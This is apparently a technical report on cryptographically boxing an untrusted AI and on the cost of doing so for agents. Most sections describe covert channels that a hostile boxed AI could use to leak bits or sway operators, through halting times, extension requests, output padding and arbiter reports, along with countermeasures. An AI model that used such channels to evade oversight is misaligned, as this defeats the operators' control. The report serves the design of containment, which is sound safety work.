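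Most discussions of boxed AI focus on the content of its answers. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) consider an Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They expect that most Oracles would try to gain more control over the world by using the content of their answers to manipulate users. An operator can remove most of this freedom by posing problems with a single right answer that a filter can check, such as the two prime factors of a large number, smaller one first. The Oracle can then only supply the factors or fail to, which gives two outcomes, or 1 bit.

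Hal can undo much of this work by choosing when to halt. Suppose the operator checks the done-flag at 20 fixed times. Hal can halt at any of them, with or without the right factors, or not halt at all. That makes 41 possible outcomes, or 5.4 bits. About four fifths of this comes from the choice of when to halt.

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010), a follow-up posted the same month as his box proposal, closed this channel. An AI gets ten minutes to give its answer to a filter. The filter reports whether the answer passed, always after exactly ten minutes. When a reader asked about an AI that had no answer and stalled for as long as possible, Christiano pointed to this rule. Stalling achieves nothing if the AI can't change what the filter reports.

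The rule was part of a larger scheme for getting a mathematical proof out of hostile AIs without letting them choose which proof. Many correct proofs usually exist, so an AI that can pick among them can choose one that contains a threat or a trick. Christiano proposed asking a new AI each time whether it could find a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until one could. Further AIs would then say whether they could find a proof of that length beginning with particular bits, such as 0 or 10, until the answers had fixed every bit. The filter would test each claimed proof and report only "yes" or "no".

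The filter can verify a "yes" but not a "no". As one reader observed, an AI that has a solution can withhold it, so it can send bits of its own choosing. Christiano had relied on threats of punishment to prevent this. He later added that the scheme doesn't work at all, after readers argued that the AIs might coordinate even without communicating. This failure doesn't affect the fixed reporting time, which doesn't depend on what the AIs want.

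### Requests for more time

An operator who worries about cutting off a nearly finished run might let Hal ask for more time. Suppose the original budget has run out and the operator will add up to 20 hours, with a check before each added hour.

If the run continues only when Hal asks, it ends the first time Hal doesn't, so only the number of requests can vary. Hal can make from 0 to 20 requests, which gives 21 outcomes, or about 4.4 bits, the same as a done-flag with 20 checks.

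Now suppose the operator has decided to add all 20 hours whether or not Hal asks, but still reads the requests to see how the work is going. Because the requests no longer affect the run, Hal can ask or stay silent at each check, whatever it did at the others. This allows 2²⁰ patterns, slightly over a million, which can carry 20 bits. If the operator doesn't intend to act on the requests, the safe course is not to decrypt them.

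Letting Hal name the amount of time also adds a lot. The table assumes that Hal asks again whenever its time runs out, and that the operator sees every request.

| What Hal can ask for | If Hal doesn't ask | Possible records | Maximum leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| one more hour, at each of 20 checks | the run ends | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| one more hour, at each of 20 checks | the run continues | 2²⁰ | 20 bits |
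| any whole number of hours, 20 in total | the run ends | 2²⁰ | 20 bits |
| any whole number of minutes, 20 hours in total, at most 20 requests | the run ends | about 10⁴³ | 143 bits |

In the third row, asking for two hours and then three leaves a different record from asking for three and then two, although both add five hours. Each of the 20 hours either is or isn't the last hour of some request, which gives 2²⁰ possible records. The fourth row gives the number of ways to choose up to 20 end points from 1,200 minutes.

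The operator can avoid most of this by having an automatic key holder handle the requests and seeing only the total time. The total can take 21 values (4.4 bits) if Hal asks in whole hours, or 1,201 values (10.2 bits) if it asks in minutes. Asking Hal to justify its requests would be far worse than any row in the table. A 100-character reason, at eight bits per character, adds up to 800 bits per request, and it is also free text from an AI pursuing a goal.

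Spacing the checks further apart lowers the number of bits per hour, but this is a poor measure of safety. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give an example from their work on secure computer systems at the US Naval Research Laboratory. A sender can transmit one bit in the first tick of a clock, a second bit over the next two ticks, a third over the next four, and so on. After n bits the time used is 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate is

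n / (2ⁿ − 1), which approaches 0 as n grows.

Information theory measures a channel's capacity by its long-run rate, so this one has a capacity of zero even though it delivers a four-bit message in 15 ticks without error. Moskowitz and Kang also mention a zero-capacity channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards. They therefore propose a "small message criterion" based partly on how long the message is and how faithfully it arrives.

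An operator who reads a request at every doubling checkpoint, and lets the run continue either way, creates almost the same channel. With 41 checkpoints up to step 2⁴⁰, Hal could send 41 bits, whereas a done-flag on that schedule gives it 5.4. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* separates systems that a small, fixed amount of information can compromise from systems that fail only if information escapes continuously at a high enough rate. A box for a dangerous AI is the first kind, so its operator should count total bits.

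### Output length

If the operator is going to decrypt a text anyway, its length hardly matters. There are 2ᴸ different texts of exactly L bits. If Hal can also write shorter ones, including an empty one, the number of possible texts is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴸ = 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1

which is just under twice as many. Variable length therefore adds less than one bit, whether L is eight or eight million. For a language model it adds far less, because dropping a token removes a much larger choice than dropping a bit. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, variable length adds about a hundred-thousandth of a bit.

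Length matters much more when the operator can see it but not the text. If the filter rejects an answer of up to 32,000 tokens, but the operator can tell its length from the number of ciphertexts, Hal has sent up to 15 bits without passing the filter. The evaluator should therefore put every answer into a fixed-size output area before the filter runs, and a rejected answer should look the same as no answer.

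Output length can also carry a message when the content is a unique, verified answer. The two factors of a 100-digit number have about 100 digits in total. If the filter ignores blanks and accepts answers of up to 1,000 characters, Hal can pad the same factors to about 900 different lengths. This lets him send almost 10 bits, and he can send more by choosing where to put the blanks. The filter can prevent this by reading the two numbers, checking them and writing them out again in a fixed layout.

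The filter's report needs the same care. In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, one reader suggested testing each answer with several arbiters, programs that look for different kinds of trickery. If each of two arbiters has a one-half chance of having an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that Hal can fool both is only one quarter. Another reader objected that nobody could be confident the flaws were unrelated. The first reader also wanted to know if an arbiter crashed, since a crash would suggest that the AI was untrustworthy.

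Using more arbiters is probably sensible even if their flaws are partly related, but reading their separate reports is not. Five arbiters that each report "yes", "no" or "crashed" can produce 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which can carry up to 7.9 bits. The evaluator can instead combine the reports under encryption into one bit that is 1 only if all five approve. This reduces what Hal can send through the reports from 7.9 bits to at most one, but the operator no longer learns about crashes, which might have helped in repairing an arbiter.

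### How much harm a few bits can do

An extension request that leaks 4.4 bits can't contain an argument, since eight bits are only enough for one character of ordinary text. In the 2010 discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano compared Hal's output to a slip of paper that an arbiter censors. Another participant found the limited length reassuring and told a reader playing the AI that the paper was "too short for you to be able to argue persuasively".

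The question of how short an output must be to be safe came up again in 2023, in the discussion of Terrisse's quantum box. A reader was unsure whether 2¹⁶ bits would be enough to persuade somebody to let the AI out. Terrisse answered that this is 8,192 characters, which seemed more than enough, and guessed that even 256 bits (32 characters) would be too many if people outside the box examined them thoroughly. Neither had evidence for a threshold, and it is hard to see how anyone could test one safely.

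Persuasion is only one way to cause harm, though. Another reader in 2010 wrote that "even a single bit is too much control" if the operator needs that bit to be 1. Suppose the operator releases any answer that passes the filter, extends the run if Hal asks for more time, and otherwise tries again on a larger computer. Hal can choose among these three responses with at most 1.6 bits, and any of them could be the operator's most important decision that year. Hal doesn't have to supply reasons, because the operator already has reasons for each rule.

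To get a release, Hal has to produce something that passes the filter, but it can get an extension or a larger computer by asking or doing nothing, whether or not it has solved the problem. Extensions and larger computers deserve more suspicion than operators are likely to give them, because extending a run feels much less dangerous than releasing an answer.

Christiano had a different reason for trusting a one-bit output, and it holds up better than the argument about persuasion. With so few possibilities, the operator can "explicitly consider everything the genie can do" before the run, where the genie is the AI. An operator can write down a response to each of two outcomes, or 21, and have colleagues check whether any response would be disastrous if a hostile AI triggered it on purpose. Nobody can check the million patterns of the ignored requests one by one, even though each pattern carries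 only as much information as two and a half characters of text.

Writing the responses down also shows which bits have any effect. If the operator responds the same way to all 21 halting times, Hal can still send 4.4 bits, but they don't influence what the operator does as long as the operator sticks to the list. The number of different responses is then a better guide to the danger than the number of outcomes. It is still worth limiting the outcomes, because people who have seen something surprising don't always stick to a list.

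A count of bits also leaves out anything the operator believes before the run, such as the fear that switching Hal off would kill humanlike minds it has created. In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a reader suggested that an AI might create extraordinary people in its mind and use them as leverage. Christiano replied that if an AI can influence people's moral decisions without saying anything, the danger exists even before anyone can design an AI, and the box doesn't increase it. He is right about what Hal can signal, but deciding to switch off a running computer is probably harder than deciding not to start it.

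### Rules for extensions and release

Holding every result until a fixed time is the simplest way to stop a program from signaling through its halting time, and Christiano's ten-minute rule requires only a clock. A random delay is weaker because, as Lampson noted, a suitable code can send information reliably through a noisy channel as long as the program has some effect on it, however small.

An automatic key holder could save computation and still report at a fixed time by stopping the run when Hal halts and sealing the result until the deadline. The report would then not reveal the halting time to the operator, but the saving would still be visible as a smaller electricity bill, an idle machine or another job that finishes early. A fixed-price contract, as in Lampson's purchase orders, keeps the saving off the operator's invoice, but the company that owns the computers can still see it.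 This may be good enough if nobody at that company makes decisions about Hal. Hiding the halting time from everybody requires running the padding in full.

The operator should either set all extensions before the run or decide them on grounds that Hal can't affect, such as whether the computers are free that weekend, whether money is left in a budget set earlier, or how long a trusted program needed for a similar problem. The lack of an answer so far isn't a valid ground, because Hal determines whether there is one. The operator therefore has to decide on the extension before decrypting the filter's verdict.

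This rule can waste useful work. An honest program that needs ten hours and five minutes returns nothing under a ten-hour budget, and starting again with a larger budget means repeating the first ten hours. An operator who finds this unacceptable can allow one yes-or-no request, at a fixed time and for a fixed amount, which lets the program send one bit. Limiting the number of requests without fixing their times lets it send much more. If the run lasts 20 hours regardless and Hal can ask for extra memory at no more than two of the hourly checks, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible patterns, or 7.7 bits.

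Granting extensions on request also sends information into the box. If Hal counts its own steps, it can tell that a request succeeded when it runs past its original limit, and so learns something about how the operator reacts. If the operator fixes extensions in advance, or decides on them for reasons unrelated to Hal's requests, Hal learns nothing about the effect of those requests.

To release an answer, the operator should decrypt one combined verdict at the fixed time and, if the answer is approved, decrypt it only in a fixed layout and size. The list of responses should also cover a verdict of "no". The safest response is to do nothing beyond any further runs already scheduled.

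A cap on the total bits over all runs guards against messages that Hal sends in instalments. Lampson required that a confined program keep no memory between calls, but that requirement isn't enough if the input reveals the date. A 64-bit cap allows 64 runs if the operator decrypts only one verdict per run at a fixed time, but only 11 if 20 checks are also visible.

The operator should count each run against the cap as the most bits it could have revealed, even if it ended in the most ordinary way. If uneventful runs counted for less, Hal could influence how many runs it gets. The cap should also apply to the total across different AIs. Christiano estimated that a cleverer version of his scheme could extract a proof a trillion bits long with about 80 questions, each to a new AI. Each AI sends one bit, but if they coordinate, as his readers feared, they could have up to 80 bits of influence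 over which proof comes out, which is more than the 64-bit cap allows.

No calculation gives the right size for the cap. The cap also doesn't protect against a single bit that would trigger a dangerous response, so the operator needs the list of responses as well. The hardest part may be keeping to the cap once the runs have used it up. If the operator would raise it because the project seemed close to success, Hal can influence the cap, since Hal's results determine how close the project seems.

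## The cost of fixing an AI agent's compute in advance

An operator who fixes the running time before a run pays extra in two ways. Each step costs more because it is encrypted, and the evaluator carries out more steps than the program needs:

cost of a boxed run = ordinary cost × slowdown factor × padding factor

Both factors matter for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many rounds and use tools such as a command line between rounds. Companies already charge for agents by the amount of computation they use, so whether anyone would box an agent depends largely on the product of the two factors.

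### Two kinds of slowdown

According to the 2024 critique of cryptographic boxing, which its author has since revised, breakthroughs in both algorithms and chips might eventually cut the slowdown factor from between 1,000 and 1,000,000 to between 10 and 100. In one direct comparison in the supporting notes, an encrypted image classifier took 1.8 seconds to recognise a handwritten digit, while the author's laptop did a similar job without encryption in 0.91 milliseconds, about 2,000 times faster.

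Christiano's estimates, in the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, cover a much wider range. In 2010 he guessed that one operation of a modern processor would take about 300 encrypted operations, and that with dedicated hardware a program might run "only a couple billion times slower". He also wrote that a factor of 100 would not surprise him if capable people worked on the problem. For languages suited to parallel computing, such as Lisp, he imagined programs running 10 times slower on 20 times as many processors, which is 200 times the computation.

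Much of the disagreement arises because the slowdown depends on the kind of program. *Virtual Secure Platform*, built ten years after Christiano's guess, has a slowdown of about two billion times, which matches his higher estimate. The language model tested by Jayashankar and colleagues slowed down only about 12,000 times. The critique's range is therefore reasonable for language models but far too low for ordinary software.

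An agent needs both text generation and tools. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded the everyday work of 43 developers with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. For an average request, the model spent 1.7 minutes generating text and the tools ran for 2.5 minutes. At a slowdown factor of 12,000, generating the text would take 14 days, and at a factor of two billion, running the tools would take about 9,500 years. Tools spend some of their running time waiting, but even if they computed for only 1 per cent of it, they would need 95 years.

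Memory adds to the problem, because the evaluator may have to process all of it at every step. One of Christiano's readers considered a memory of 500 megabytes, but Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured memory use of up to 28 gigabytes in the isolated environments where agents run their tools. A boxed agent would probably have to do without ordinary software and work mainly by generating text.

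### Nine seconds for one multiplication

According to the critique, multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about 9 seconds with the best current methods. An ordinary processor takes about a nanosecond, so encryption would make the multiplication about nine billion times slower. That is 9,000 times the largest slowdown in the critique's own range.

Nine seconds also looks too high for a large machine. A multiplication that keeps the lowest 32 bits takes about 3,000 logic gates, slightly fewer than there are in the processor Matsuoka and colleagues built. Eight graphics cards could compute a full cycle of that processor in 0.79 seconds, so a multiplication would have taken roughly a second on the same cards if its gates could run in parallel equally well. That is still about a billion times slower than an unencrypted multiplication, but it is a poor guide to the slowdown for language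 models, because their encryption schemes carry out thousands of multiplications in one operation.

The critique's formula for the total cost is a more serious mistake. It makes the cost proportional to

λ⁴ × 2ᴸ

where λ is the security level, typically about 128, and L is the circuit depth, the number of operations that must run one after another. Each extra layer would double the cost, so a hundred layers would multiply it by about 10³⁰. But *Virtual Secure Platform* finished a program of 1,216 cycles, each of them many gates deep, in 16 minutes.

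This exponential growth occurs in simple schemes without bootstrapping, where each layer of multiplications squares the noise. The number of digits in the noise doubles with every layer, so after L layers the key has to be about 2ᴸ times as long. With bootstrapping, the total computation is roughly the number of gates multiplied by the computation per bootstrapped gate, and depth only limits how much of the work can run in parallel. The critique's author meant the formula to include bootstrapping, which should have removed the exponential term. The argument against boxing doesn't need that term, since a measured factor of 12,000 is already very high.

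### Chips for encrypted computation

In early 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip designed for homomorphic encryption. *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the chip does encrypted arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Intel Xeon processor. *Intel’s Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (Privacy Guides, 2026) adds that this range covers seven key operations, and that the work began five years earlier in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

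These figures do not show how much slowdown remains. According to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, encrypted computing can take thousands or even tens of thousands of times as long on today's processors and graphics cards. Dividing 10,000 by Intel's 5,000-fold speedup would suggest only a twofold slowdown, but Intel measured that speedup against encrypted work on a Xeon. AI companies run language models on graphics cards, which are much faster than a Xeon at this kind of arithmetic.

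Suppose a graphics card does encrypted arithmetic 200 times as fast as the Xeon (an invented figure). A chip 5,000 times as fast as the Xeon would then be 25 times as fast as the graphics card, and the slowdown factor for a language model would fall from 12,000 to 480. A real estimate would require testing Heracles on a whole language model. In Intel's much smaller demonstration, the chip checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes Heracles as a proof of concept that could be scaled up but is not yet a useful accelerator.

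Special chips may also be able to reduce the slowdown only so far. Encrypted data take up far more space than ordinary data, and The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use?* describes the resulting delays as an obstacle for business customers. The critique's author estimates that encryption increases the data and the number of operations by a factor of 100 to 1,000 whatever the hardware. If so, a slowdown factor of 10 would also require better encryption schemes, or chips that perform each operation much faster than a graphics card does.

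### How much agent runs vary

The padding factor depends on how much running times vary. Zhu and colleagues report averages and percentiles, so one can calculate the budget needed to finish 90 or 99 per cent of jobs. A request here is one instruction from a developer, and a session can contain many requests.

| What the budget limits | Average | Budget to finish 90% | Budget to finish 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
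| Cost of a request | $1.01 | $2.44 (2.4 times the average) | $9.33 (9.2 times) |
| Time spent generating text for a request | 1.7 minutes | 3.7 minutes (2.2 times) | 13.6 minutes (8.0 times) |
| Cost of a session | $9.70 | $13.40 (1.4 times) | $178 (18 times) |

Half of all sessions cost 61 cents or less, but a few enormous sessions raise the average. The 90 per cent budget for sessions looks cheap only in comparison with that average.

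Everyday requests range from quick questions to long programming jobs, but some agents' run lengths also vary widely within a single benchmark. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports runs of Google's Gemma model on ADE-Bench, a set of data analysis tasks. With its reasoning mode off, the model took 108.8 turns on average and 786 in the longest run, so a fixed budget large enough for every run would be 7.2 times the average. The model often got stuck trying to edit files, and 95 per cent of its 2,757 attempts to do so failed. With reasoning on, the average fell to 18 turns. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage a changing workload, the longest tenth of runs by the Kimi K3 model took at least three times as many steps as its median run.

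A budget that suits one agent may not suit another. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compares six agents tied near the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Their median token use differed by a factor of 7.3.

An agent's token use can also vary between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) also found wide variation in token use between repeated runs.

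Predicting how much compute a task needs would reduce the padding, but it is difficult. Bai and colleagues asked each agent to inspect the problem and estimate its own token use. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and all eight models guessed too low. Human judgement was not much better. Of the tasks that experts thought would take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a more promising result, a test run that uses little compute and can predict how much a new task will need. For a boxed AI, the prediction should come from a trusted program, since Hal could use its own estimate to send a message.

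The longest runs are often the least useful. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy tended to peak at a medium cost, and that agents repeated views and edits of the same files more in expensive runs. A budget that cuts off the longest 10 per cent of runs may therefore lose much less than 10 per cent of the correct answers. For many jobs, a padding factor of 2 or 3 is probably more realistic than 9.

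### A running time with a heavy tail

A simple model shows why the last few runs are so expensive. Suppose every run takes at least 1 unit of time, and the chance that it takes longer than t is

P(T > t) = t^(−1.5)

Run lengths here follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 and mean 3. The distribution has a heavy tail, so very long runs are rare but still account for much of the total compute. To leave only a fraction q of runs unfinished, the operator needs a budget of (1/q)^(2/3).

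| Share of runs finished | Budget | Budget divided by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 21.5 | 7.2 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 33 |

Each tenfold reduction in unfinished runs requires a budget 4.6 times as large. The factor of 7.2 for finishing 99 per cent of runs is close to the 8.0 and 9.2 calculated above for coding requests.

Checking the done-flag at doubling intervals keeps the cost of each run below twice its running time. In this model the average is lower still. The evaluator runs the stretch from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹ only if the program is unfinished at 2ᵏ, which has probability 2^(−1.5k). The stretch is 2ᵏ units long, so it adds 2^(−k/2) to the average cost. The total is

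1 + (1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + …) = 4.4

or about 1.5 times the mean. With checks at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128, the operator finishes 99.9 per cent of runs and leaks at most 3 bits. A fixed budget with the same reliability costs more than 20 times as much.

An operator who wants no leakage can sometimes save computation by making several short attempts. If the length of a run depends entirely on chance, three independent attempts, each limited to 4.6 units, give a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one will finish. Together they take 14 units, whereas a single attempt with the same reliability needs 100. The evaluator always runs all three and selects a finished answer under encryption. This works less well if some tasks are inherently long, because all three attempts at those tasks will run out of time. Repeated runs of the same task typically differ in length by a factor of two, which suggests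 that the task accounts for much of the variation.

### A queue of tasks inside the box

With a budget of 21.5 units, the average run does 2.6 units of useful work and then idles for the other 19. An operator with many tasks could queue them so that the next task fills the idle time. None of the works discussed so far describes such a queue for an encrypted box, so the following design is original to this report.

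1. The key holder encrypts a list of tasks and sets one budget for the whole list.
2. The evaluator starts the first task. At fixed intervals it carries out a loading step, which uses the done-flag as a weight. If the flag is 1, this step stores the result and loads the next task. If the flag is 0, it changes nothing.
3. The evaluator continues until the shared budget runs out, without learning how many tasks have finished.
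4. All results leave together at the end, each in its own fixed-size slot.

Long and short tasks partly balance out, so the shared budget can be much closer to the average. But when running times have a heavy tail, a single enormous task can use up the budget. In the Pareto model, the chance that one of N tasks takes longer than x is about N × x^(−1.5). For a 99 per cent chance of finishing the whole list, the operator therefore needs a budget of roughly

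3N + (100N)^(2/3)

| Tasks in the queue | Shared budget | Budget divided by the average total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 764 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5,150 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 1.3 |

The second term of the formula is the allowance for an unusually long task. To halve this allowance per task, the operator needs eight times as many tasks in the queue. If the exponent were 1 or less, the mean would be infinite, and the operator could not bring the budget close to it however long the queue was.

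A long task also delays every task behind it. Chang and colleagues describe this problem on ordinary servers, where tasks that share one component can differ 32-fold in how long they take. The operator can limit the delay by stopping any task that reaches 21.5 units. Separate budgets for 100 tasks would then total 2,150 units, while a shared budget of only about 340 units gives a 99 per cent chance that every task can run until it finishes or reaches the limit. With either kind of budget, about one task in a hundred remains unfinished.

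The queue adds some work. The evaluator can't determine which task comes next, so every loading step has to process the whole list. The queue also hides when the current task began, so with a language model the evaluator can no longer determine the length of the current context. It has to allow for the longest permitted context at every step, which could cancel much of the saving.

A hostile AI can defeat the queue by using its full allowance on every task, so that the 340 units are enough for only 15 of the 100 tasks. The operator would get fewer answers, but the AI would gain no extra way to signal to the outside, provided all results leave at the end. If results could leave at any of ten fixed times, each of the 100 tasks would have 11 possible outcomes, counting failure, and the AI could send up to 346 bits. The interpreter should also hide the clock from the tasks, or the AI could use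 the length of one task to send a message to the next.

### Does the cost rule out boxing?

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that long agent tasks cost an average of $48.40 and take an average of 94 minutes across the models tested. The table below multiplies these averages by four slowdown factors, with padding factors taken from the Pareto model. It assumes that tools slow down no more than the model does, which strongly favors the box.

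| Slowdown factor | Cost without padding | Cost with doubling checks | Cost with a budget for 99% | Time without padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $484 | $730 | $3,500 | 16 hours |
| 100 | $4,840 | $7,300 | $35,000 | 6.5 days |
| 12,000 | $581,000 | $870,000 | $4.2 million | 2.2 years |
| 1,000,000 | $48 million | $73 million | $350 million | 179 years |

At present, the slowdown factor alone makes a boxed agent uncompetitive. With a slowdown of 12,000, removing all the padding would save millions of dollars per task, but the task would still cost over half a million dollars and take more than two years. The padding factor would be comparable to the slowdown only if better chips and algorithms reduced the slowdown to about 10. A padding factor of 7 would then raise the cost of a boxed agent from 10 times that of an ordinary one to 70 times.

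The critique's author doubts that companies would pay even the lower price. The laboratories best able to build a box make their money by deploying AI, and the author finds it implausible that they would accept even a tenfold increase in training costs. Special chips would take years to produce in quantity, and ordinary AI hardware would improve in the meantime.

The critique also applies to training. Developers choose the number of training steps in advance, so training needs hardly any padding, but the slowdown from encryption alone would make it prohibitively expensive. At a 12,000-fold slowdown, a $100 million training run would cost $1.2 trillion. Training the AI unencrypted and boxing it afterwards would avoid this cost but leave the operator unprotected during training.

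Another objection would remain even if boxing were cheap. Whoever held the keys would control access to a very powerful AI. The critique's author suggests dividing control among many parties, but estimates that running the encrypted computation jointly would multiply its cost by another 100 or more. (Terrisse's factor of 3 was for a joint computation that replaced homomorphic encryption.)

The case for boxing is stronger when runs are rare and the stakes are high. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* presented the box as a way to quarantine dangerous code "at great expense". A boxed run doesn't have to compete with a commercial coding agent if the operator would otherwise consider the AI too dangerous to run. $4.2 million is about 4 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run, and a government or large company could pay that for an important proof checkable by a filter.

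Buying more computation is easier than shortening the running time, because a language model generates its tokens one after another. Jayashankar and colleagues sped up their encrypted pass 5.6 times by using eight graphics cards instead of one. With the same speedup, the average agent task would take about five months without padding and almost three years if padded to a budget that covers 99 per cent of tasks. Those estimates also assume that encryption slows a frontier model no more than it slowed the 8-billion-parameter model they tested.

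The slowdown therefore rules out boxing for everyday agents unless it falls at least a hundredfold. A rare boxed run is more plausible if the task needs no ordinary software and the answer will still be useful months later. Even then, a competitor willing to run the same AI without a box could have the answer in an hour and a half.
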